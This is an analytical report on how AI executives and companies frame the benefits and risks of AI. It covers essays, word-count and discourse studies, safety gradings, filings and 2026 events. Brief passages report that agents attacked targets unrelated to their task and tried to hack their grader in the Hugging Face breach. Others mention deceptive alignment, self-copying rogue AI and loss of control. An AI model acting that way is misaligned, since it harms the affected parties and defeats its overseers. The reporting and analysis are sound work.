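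Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked very well. This helps his case only if drugs developed with AI also have large effects. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test, since it takes decades to see whether people live longer. He concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it.

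### Barkett's four rhetorical operations

To explain how the two essays give their authors authority over the future, Barkett uses the "sociotechnical imaginary", a concept from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other. The term means a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions support and act out in public, and that seems achievable through science or technology. Jasanoff and Kim first studied national visions, such as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted nuclear power. Barkett extends the idea to companies, and worries that voters cannot remove Altman or Amodei as they can a government whose vision they dislike.

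One of the four operations Barkett finds in both essays is what he or she calls self-exemption, in which the writer disclaims prophecy but then makes prophecies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most disease. The evidence from Altman is weaker, because the statement Barkett cites, "it will not be an entirely positive story", admits a risk without disclaiming prophecy. Barkett also says that both essays open with self-exemption, whereas SiliconANGLE presents Altman's admission as part of his conclusion. Altman's remark that the future will be "so bright that no one can do it justice" in writing would have been a better example, since he made it while forecasting massive prosperity.

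Both men also present AGI as the next step in a long history, which makes it seem inevitable. Altman traces that history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age whose path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He explains the whole advance by saying that "deep learning worked", leaving out the people who chose to pay for it. Amodei writes of democracy and the rule of law that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI would get people there faster. Barkett is largely right about this. Amodei says elsewhere in his essay that the basic development of AI seems inevitable unless the risks derail everything. Altman is less fatalistic than Barkett suggests, because people have to supply the compute, the energy and the will.

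Barkett's third operation, "qualified acknowledgment", means admitting a problem and then making it part of the optimistic case. Altman concedes that AI will disrupt work, then writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He compares today's workers to lamplighters, whose job nobody now misses. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and people's resistance to change, but says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

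Elsewhere in the paper, Barkett suggests asking whether a writer's admission narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's admissions often narrow his claims, unlike Altman's admissions about work. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since experiments take time. Because institutions are weak and governments may say no, he is less confident about growth than about medicine, and expects perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within the period.

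The difference matters most for democracy. Barkett reads Amodei as claiming that AGI will give liberal democracy a permanent structural advantage, an "eternal 1991". But Amodei writes that he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", and that it may well help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He presents the "eternal 1991" as an optimistic outcome if a coalition of democracies acts very skilfully. He thinks AI might structurally favour democracy only once that coalition controls the most powerful systems.

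Lastly, Barkett argues that both writers imply their companies are indispensable without saying so. Altman writes that "We will solve the remaining problems", where "we" might mean OpenAI or all of humanity. Amodei ends on the "opportunity to play some small role in making it real". Neither discusses rivals or revenue, and Barkett argues that leaving these out helps the companies, because a company that seems to be serving humanity doesn't look like a business. Barkett counts it as self-promotion that Amodei mostly leaves Anthropic out, but a critic could have said the same if he had praised the company at length, so the claim would be hard to disprove. Barkett also says that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI, but Amodei writes that "powerful market forces" drive AI's development and will bring many of its benefits anyway, in which case the world could probably get those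 benefits without Anthropic.

Barkett's largest claim is that two rivals with different cultures and every reason to sound different still wrote essays with the same structure, so the structure must come partly from their companies' position. Barkett allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. Optimistic essays in general may also work this way. A campaigner for solar power might also begin with the discovery of fire, admit some difficulties and say "we" throughout. The paper includes no essays by people who don't run AI companies, so it can't separate the effect of running one from the habits of the genre.

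Two essays about the upside also cannot show how companies divide their attention between benefits and risks. Amodei says at the start that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right". Barkett does not claim that readers accepted either vision, and describes the imaginary as still forming.

OpenAI has since adopted Sam Altman's phrase "the Intelligence Age" as a company label. It aired its first television advertisement during the Super Bowl, and its *Introducing the Intelligence Age* linked the broadcast to "what Sam has called the Intelligence Age". In August 2026 it launched a newsroom series called *Intelligence Age*, with pieces on subjects such as the future of the firm. This is the kind of institutional backing that Jasanoff and Kim had in mind. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* also travelled widely. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026)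 put its readership at nearly 600,000 and summed up its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary goes too far, since Altman also wrote of "whole classes of jobs going away" and put making AI reliably act on people's long-term wishes ahead of making it widely available. But if an experienced journalist read it that way, other readers probably did too.

### Why Amodei usually says little about benefits

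Before making any predictions, Amodei explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's upside. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits regardless, but people can still change how large the risks are, so talking about risks does more good. He worries that AI companies that dwell on benefits look like propagandists, and he thinks too much "talking your book", or promoting what one has a stake in, is bad for the soul. He also dislikes grandiosity and science-fiction trappings such as uploaded minds, which make people take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them.

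These reasons count against treating *Machines of Loving Grace* as typical of Anthropic. Amodei said the company would "probably continue, overall, to talk a lot about risks", and in January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers. If he usually said little about benefits, the essay Barkett analysed is an exception.

Barkett treats the explanation as part of the performance, since a man who says he distrusts prophets is more believable as a prophet himself. Both accounts fit the essay equally well, so close reading cannot show which is right, but a count of what Anthropic publishes each month could. The explanation also does not help readers understand OpenAI, whose chief executive has never said that he avoids the subject.

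Amodei's first reason for saying little about many of the benefits is that he thinks they are coming anyway. A company could therefore publish very little about cures and still be extremely optimistic about them.

### Whether the promises close off debate

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It describes a mythology in which AGI is so powerful, and its benefits so large, that any present drawback looks small by comparison. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He reasoned that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so they should build the data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute replies that climate change also calls for political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes,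 which an AI system can't supply through intelligence alone. It adds that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work, whereas people who invoke AGI often don't.

That last complaint applies much better to Altman's prediction of a space colony than to Amodei's predictions about medicine. Amodei explains his mechanism in enough detail for a biologist to dispute it. He also agrees with the institute that technology is not the only obstacle to progress on climate change. And he asks governments to do a great deal, from restricting rivals' access to chips to paying for health campaigns in poor countries, so he gives them no excuse for inaction.

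A defender of the companies can also argue that large benefits deserve weight simply because they are large. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will cut that number by 95%, and that a proposed rule would delay the cut by a year. The expected toll of the delay would be about 950,000 deaths. It would be a serious mistake for a legislator to ignore those deaths, or to ignore that the rule might also prevent deaths and might not delay cancer research at all. For example, limiting the power supply of a data centre that makes advertising videos probably wouldn't delay cancer research.

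A promise can inform the debate when the speaker says how large the benefit would be, how likely it is, and how it bears on the decision at hand. Schmidt's argument, as the institute reports it, does not include the likelihood. Amodei estimates how large the benefits would be and describes in words his confidence about each field, but he gives no probabilities.

The AI Now Institute also relies on the view that AGI is far off. It cites an early 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That result looks much less credible now. But the institute's main argument doesn't depend on it, because even if AGI arrived tomorrow, people would still have to decide who pays for the data centres and who gets the medicines.

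Barkett also says that futures in which AI develops more slowly, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear" in the essays. This is mostly true of pace and ownership, but less true of how people would live afterwards. Amodei says the present economic system will eventually stop making sense, and he discusses several possible replacements, from a universal basic income to an economy run by AI systems. By 30 November 2026 one company had also raised the question of limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

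### What had come true by late 2026

In the same statement, OpenAI says AI is already bringing faster scientific discovery, new businesses, help in finding treatments and stronger national security. The passage gives no figures for these benefits and names no treatment.

The clearest results are in science, especially mathematics. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI can now do that. Cheeky Pint introduced its October 2026 interview with Altman by describing OpenAI's internal work on proofs for problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This progress bears out part of what both men promised, and the limits on AI that Amodei described would lead one to expect that part first. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, recruit patients or persuade a ministry, so success in mathematics is good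 evidence that AI has become very capable but much weaker evidence that it will make biology advance ten times as fast.

Altman's claim about scientists' productivity is harder to judge. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we already hear from scientists" that AI has made them two or three times as productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't risen by as much. Mowshowitz answers in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that contracts and institutions keep pay from adjusting quickly. He is right that wages are a poor test over a year or two, but Altman was relying on what scientists had told him, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

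The medical promises are not due until the 2030s at the earliest. The economic ones depend on how fast people adopt the technology, and Altman has changed his mind about that. In an August 2026 interview, he said that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected rapid upheaval in the software industry, but had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). As an example, he said that he still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he did twenty years ago, even though he has Codex, OpenAI's own agent.

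## Measurements of the balance between benefits and risks

Barkett's close reading covers two essays, but OpenAI alone posted more than four hundred articles on its website in under ten years. Researchers have tried to measure this larger output by counting words, coding documents about safety and grading how openly executives discuss catastrophe. They found that the leading companies write a great deal about safety and risk. But the companies often use the word "safety" to introduce good news, and none of these researchers counted the promised benefits in the same texts, so their results don't measure the balance between benefits and risks.

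### Counting words on OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count together, and counted the mentions of each concept by year. They also read the articles that used any form of the word "ethics". The table gives their counts for selected years, with totals for the whole period.

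| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 | 1,688 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 | 886 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 | 576 |
| Responsible | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 | 141 |
| Benefiting humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

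Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced OpenAI's new chief compliance officer, and the word was part of his old job title at Uber. A larger share of OpenAI's research publications used it (31 of 180, or 17%).

(The "ethics" row looks slightly low. Five of the 16 articles used the word two or three times, which makes at least 21 mentions. The row may count articles, or only the exact word. The gap between ethics and safety is far too wide for this to matter.)

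Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety, and that this favours technical and compliance work over questions of justice. They call this ethics-washing, meaning the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation. The counts support their point about vocabulary, but to establish ethics-washing they would have to compare OpenAI's language with its conduct, which they recommend for future research. The counts can also miss ethical discussion that doesn't use the word "ethics", such as discussion of unfair treatment of job applicants.

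The counts are weak evidence of how OpenAI balances benefits against risks. The 45-to-one ratio of "safe" and "risk" combined to "benefiting humanity" compares two of the most common words in the field with one stock phrase. The yearly table has no row for words such as "cure", "faster" or "productivity". The totals are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so part of the almost elevenfold rise in mentions of safety between 2022 and 2024 may only reflect OpenAI posting more articles.

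### Why word counts mislead

OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year. Wilfley and colleagues found that the early mentions were mostly technical, so the peak does not reflect a sudden interest in government. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. The 2019 peak for "safety" is also partly due to a technical use, the name of Safety Gym, a set of training environments that OpenAI released that year.

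A harder problem is that the word "safe" can indicate either a benefit or a risk. The statement "Our model is safe" reassures customers, so it is closer to a benefit than to a warning. "Our model could help someone make a pathogen" discloses a grave risk but contains neither "safe" nor "risk".

Suppose a company launches a model called Orchard 3 with this invented paragraph:

> Safety is central to Orchard 3, our safest model yet. Our safety team tested it for a wide range of risks, and it gives half as many harmful answers as Orchard 2. Hospitals can use it to spot cancers earlier, and small firms can finish a week's accounts in an hour. It may still invent facts, so we ask users to check its work.

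A researcher could score a paragraph by counting risk words ("safe", "risk" and "harm") and benefit words ("benefit", "opportunity" and "progress"). Or she could split it into claims and ask what a reader would learn from each.

| Claim | Keywords found | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is at the heart of Orchard 3 | 1 risk word | Assurance |
| It is the company's safest model | 1 risk word | Assurance |
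| The safety team tested it for many risks | 2 risk words | Assurance |
| It gives half as many harmful answers as before | 1 risk word | Assurance |
| Hospitals can spot cancers earlier | None | Benefit |
| Small firms can finish a week's accounts in an hour | None | Benefit |
| It may invent facts | None | Risk |
| **Total** | **5 risk words, 0 benefit words** | **4 assurances, 2 benefits, 1 risk** |

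A keyword count classifies the paragraph as entirely about risk, but most of its claims are reassurances, and claims about benefits outnumber claims about risks by two to one. The count also misses the only sentence in which the company admits a fault.

Coding by claim takes more judgement. "Half as many harmful answers" reassures the reader but also implies that the model still gives some, so a second coder might call it a risk, which would leave two risks and two benefits. Researchers need a written rule for such sentences, for example to record what a sentence asserts and ignore what it implies. Otherwise the result for a short text can depend on who coded it.

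### What companies write when they write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 25 relevant results per company, all collected by July 2025. The set contains 38 updates (such as posts about new committees), 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers separately coded random batches of documents and revised their list of codes together, then one of them coded the whole set. The researchers used critical discourse analysis and did not score the documents for optimism.

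The companies openly discussed serious dangers in these documents. Anthropic wrote about terrorists or states using AI to create biological weapons. Google described deceptive alignment, in which an AI system recognises that its goals conflict with human instructions and works around the safeguards. To explain the problem, Anthropic compared its tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations, and Google imagined a robot barista that delivers coffee as fast as possible by throwing the cup.

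De and colleagues found the companies much vaguer about accountability, by which the researchers mean the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies promised care in advance and spread that duty among themselves, governments, researchers and users, but left it unclear who would face consequences if something went wrong. This is the study's most useful finding because even someone who rejects the researchers' politics could check it by searching the same 75 documents for any sentence about who would compensate an injured person.

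Some of the documents use safety to argue about regulation. Google warned that the wrong liability rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety", while Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". OpenAI wrote that it cannot predict in the laboratory every way people will use or abuse its technology, so it should release systems gradually and learn from the results. This statement both admits uncertainty and argues for releasing the product. A coder who had to mark it as either "benefit" or "risk" would miss part of its meaning.

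In a November 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI defined safety partly in terms of benefits, as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Under this definition, a post about making ChatGPT more useful to doctors could reasonably count as a safety post.

De and colleagues searched for words like "harm" and discarded marketing pages, so the documents they collected were bound to discuss risk. These documents can show how a company talks about risk once it has raised the subject, but not how often it raises it. De and colleagues also considered Microsoft but left it out because most of its documents addressed business customers.

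Counting a company's safety research is an even weaker guide to what it tells the public, and is better evidence of where it puts its staff. A company could publish dozens of papers on detecting deception in AI models without mentioning the subject in its advertisements, and few members of the public read the papers. A safety paper may also contain good news, such as a safeguard that worked. Using companies' own labels doesn't solve the problem. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety" by July 2025, of which only 7 used any form of "ethics" in the text, and that it had changed the tag on *Planning for AGI and beyond* after publication.

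### Grading how openly companies discuss catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, asks outside experts twice a year to grade AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas. One of the 37 indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders publicly discuss extreme risks, such as mass casualties or human extinction.

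Each reviewer gave a single grade for all ten indicators under "information sharing", including this one, and could weight them freely. The grades in the table below therefore also reflect matters such as whether a company publishes the hidden instructions it gives its models, so the descriptions are better evidence on this indicator than the grades.

| Company | The company's own channels | Its leaders | Grade for information sharing |
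|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent in warning of extreme risks | Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% | B+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses them | Altman sometimes does, and has become slightly more optimistic | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely mentions them, according to the previous edition | Hassabis and Legg often do in interviews; Google's chief executive does not | B− |
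| Meta | Historically quiet, with more emphasis since 2025 | Zuckerberg treats deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk | D+ |
| xAI | Does not discuss them | Musk has warned of them since 2014 | D |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D or a D−. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". The index leaves out Microsoft, as De and colleagues did.

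Researchers should keep corporate channels apart from interviews, as the example of Google DeepMind shows. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be. In his own interview with Fridman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised the speed that self-improving AI could bring, and at the Paris AI summit in 2025 he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that corporate communications rarely mentioned extreme risks, though De and colleagues found the passage on deceptive alignment on a Google site. Someone who read only the company's posts would get a much calmer picture than someone who listened to Hassabis. The gap is even wider at xAI, where almost all the warnings come from Musk.

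For OpenAI, the institute infers a trend from Altman's remarks. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he was writing that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable". The change in tone is real, but the remarks come from different occasions, and the last is from an essay written to persuade readers that things would go well. Establishing a trend would require the same kind of statement from each year. The institute's evidence also predates the warnings of September 2026 and OpenAI's November statement on keeping people in control, so its description of him as "slightly more optimistic" may be out of date.

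The evidence that Meta has changed is weak. The institute cites Meta's new safety framework, although the institute's rules exclude such frameworks from this indicator. It also cites a paper in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned of engineered bioweapons, but he co-wrote it before joining the company. Since joining, he has said that people won't "hire us for the job" of building a personal AI if Meta does it irresponsibly, which is as much about sales as about catastrophic risk.

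The institute's campaigning probably affects the grades more than it affects the quotations. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. Two of the ten indicators under information sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute. One rewards completing its survey, and the other rewards endorsing its 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the institute counts executives' signatures on that statement as evidence of openness. In the institute's announcement of the results, he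 complained that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". A panel that considered the risks exaggerated might well have given Mistral a better grade.

The institute's summary also describes the public messaging of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as "reassuring". That description is hard to reconcile with the institute's own evidence, which includes Musk telling a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all".

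Even with a neutral panel, the indicator would not measure balance, because it doesn't count mentions of benefits. An executive who warned of extinction once a month and promised cures every day could score well.

### The same company before different audiences

OpenAI has addressed several audiences in very different terms. It promoted "the Intelligence Age" in its Super Bowl advertisement, and at the GPT-6 Astra launch it paired demonstrations with a call for better monitoring. Its starkest description of danger appeared in a 2026 policy paper that few viewers of the advertisement are likely to have read. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed that governments coordinate "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled".

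In testimony to the US Congress in 2023, Altman said that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", as De and colleagues note, and he also asked legislators for federal licensing and outside audits. These statements are compatible because the first was about products already in use, while licensing would mainly have guarded against more capable ones. In 2025 he told legislators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is better evidence of a change in his view of regulation than of the growing optimism the institute sees in it, since someone can fear a technology and still think that a licensing office would handle it badly.

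Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to make biological weapons within two or three years. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 gave the company's warnings at greater length. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, close to the 29% that Chakravorti got by counting words. In SpaceX's filing, risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%.

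Those 93 pages cover anything that could hurt shareholders, not only dangerous AI, so they include both the risk of losing key staff and the risk of AI acting on its own. Nolan found damage to Amodei's reputation in the same section as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even the warnings about AI often end with consequences for the company. Anthropic says that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Only the first of these directly concerns the public. A researcher who used the filing to measure candour would need to record who bears each risk, as well as how many pages the risks fill.

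Anthropic also used the filing to present itself as part of the solution to AI's risks. In a letter to investors, its founders wrote that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". That sentence gives benefits and dangers equal space. Because a legal duty to list risks does not explain this balance, the sentence is better evidence of what the company chose to emphasize than the length of the risk section is.

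In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This could matter a great deal to the public, because AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to prepare for what comes next. Yet "progress" would count as a benefit in the keyword scheme used on Orchard 3.

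None of these studies measured advertising. Wilfley and colleagues used news and research articles, De and colleagues excluded marketing, and the institute looked at blogs, testimony and leaders' statements. Advertisers have little reason to dwell on danger, so all three studies probably overstate how much of what an ordinary person sees is about risk.

### Coding benefits and risks side by side

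To measure the balance directly, researchers would have to code benefits and risks in the same texts, by the same rules, for several companies. They could collect one year of material from six companies and divide it into product announcements, other web articles, advertisements, executives' interviews and posts, testimony, and securities filings. They would need to save each text on the day it appeared, since companies edit their pages. They could code every text in channels that have only a few, such as testimony. In other channels they should choose texts at random, because searching for a word like "safety" would return too many texts that discuss risks.

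A researcher would need a sample of about 385 independent claims to estimate, within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share that disclose a risk. Claims in the same document tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If every document contained ten claims with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,080 claims, or 108 documents, for each company in each channel.

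Coders would label each claim as a benefit, a risk, an assurance or none of these. They would also record how specific the claim is, how large the effect would be, how likely the company says the effect is and who would experience it. Where possible, researchers should remove the companies' names first so that coders' opinions of a company don't influence how they code its claims.

At least two people should code a good share of the claims separately. Their raw agreement is not enough, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

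κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of claims, and each labels 50% of them benefits, 30% assurances and 20% risks. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of claims, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.76. A common rule of thumb is that firm conclusions require a kappa of at least 0.8 and tentative ones about 0.67. The researchers should also report agreement on risk claims separately, since coders could agree on almost every benefit but often disagree about which claims are risks.

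AI models could now do most of the coding cheaply. Researchers would still have to check a sample of it against coding done by people, and should use models from several companies in case one is biased toward the company that made it.

Anyone measuring this balance would also have to decide how much each text counts. Suppose a company publishes 90 articles in which 60% of the claims are about risk, and 10,000 people read each one. It also runs one advertisement, entirely about benefits, which 100 million people see. Each text contains the same number of claims. If every text counts equally, 59% of the company's claims are about risk. If each text counts in proportion to its audience, the figure is about 0.5%.

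## Warnings from the same companies and the dispute over motives

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Executives rarely say such things about their own products, and people have argued about these executives' motives ever since. The argument intensified sharply in September 2026, when Altman and Amodei both called for slower AI progress while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

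### From the extinction statement to an appeal for calm

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think people would all go extinct and that "it's going to be great". He kept this more optimistic tone through *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025.

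Amodei, by contrast, added a warning about job losses, a danger much closer to most people's lives. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Angelo (2026) recalls in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. He repeated the forecast in January 2026, at Davos and in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, giving a timeframe of one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

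The period Amodei gave runs from January 2027 to January 2031, so his prediction can't be proved wrong yet. In the spring of 2026 there was little sign of the job losses he predicted. Angelo notes that American employers added 178,000 jobs that March, and that in a survey of 6,000 executives the vast majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations. But entry-level office jobs are a small part of the workforce, so losses there would be slow to appear in national totals, and the figures predate the models of autumn 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that he gave these warnings so that governments and businesses could adapt, and not to be a "prophet of doom". He proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses proved lasting, long-term income support.

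In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discussed jobs but also warned that AI might seize power, that autocrats might use it for repression and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons, Semafor reported. He disliked the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, which he thought too close to religion or science fiction. But he also regretted that the focus had since shifted towards AI's opportunities, because people were now "considerably closer to real danger" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

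Three months later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, asked people to tone down their talk about AI. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. A week earlier a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction. Lehane criticised both "doomers" and people who promise endless leisure, but he wanted companies to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families. Altman made much the same complaint in August.

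### September 2026

A month later he warned the United Nations. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably. Amodei gave both as his reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September.

Amodei's first concern was recursive self-improvement, which he said had been driving much faster progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. His second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The agents did little damage, but he worried that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could within six to twelve months take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds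 of billions of dollars in damage.

That window runs from March to September 2027, which makes this one of the more specific warnings any executive has given. It is still hard to judge, because he described what such a swarm "could" do if developers failed to improve their safeguards. If nothing of the kind happens in 2027, he may have been wrong, or people may have listened.

Amodei proposed three steps:

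1. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

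He defined pacing as continuing to train models but taking enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that companies had done so. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because there was little to learn from the models of the day. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

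*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman soon set out his own view in a post on X, described in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). He wrote that AI could go very badly if people lost control of it, or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power. Protecting against one danger can worsen the other, since the easiest way to keep a powerful technology under control is to let very few people have it. He called the way between the two dangers a "narrow middle path".

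On 23 September both men briefed the UN Security Council, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. They spoke after Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He proposed that companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. That rule is looser than his statement about risk, which, taken literally, would rule out training any powerful model because nobody can prove that the risk is zero. He also asked for common testing standards and rapid reporting of incidents.

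Speaking by video, Amodei called AI the most important issue in global security and suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using it to make biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and said that AI, "if managed poorly", could endanger all of humanity.

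Both men also had achievements to promote. Altman told the Council that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Amodei's company had announced that morning that Claude had found a new enzyme system. Amodei added that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models since first calling for a slower pace. Amodei worded his promise loosely enough to allow those releases. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models that month, a more substantial step than anything either man said in New York.

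### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Two months later, the companies were using warnings about human control to criticise each other. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She reported that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some human decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

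Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposed letting AI govern, but said that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish could save many lives. He also thought it might make sense to slow some uses to protect jobs (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

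Governing is harder to separate from doing a task than his examples suggest. If a hospital lets an AI system rank patients for scarce transplants and the doctors approve its list every time, the system is doing a task but also deciding who lives. Mills's report and Amodei's denial can both be accurate if Amodei rejects deliberately surrendering authority while some of his colleagues expect people to delegate it gradually.

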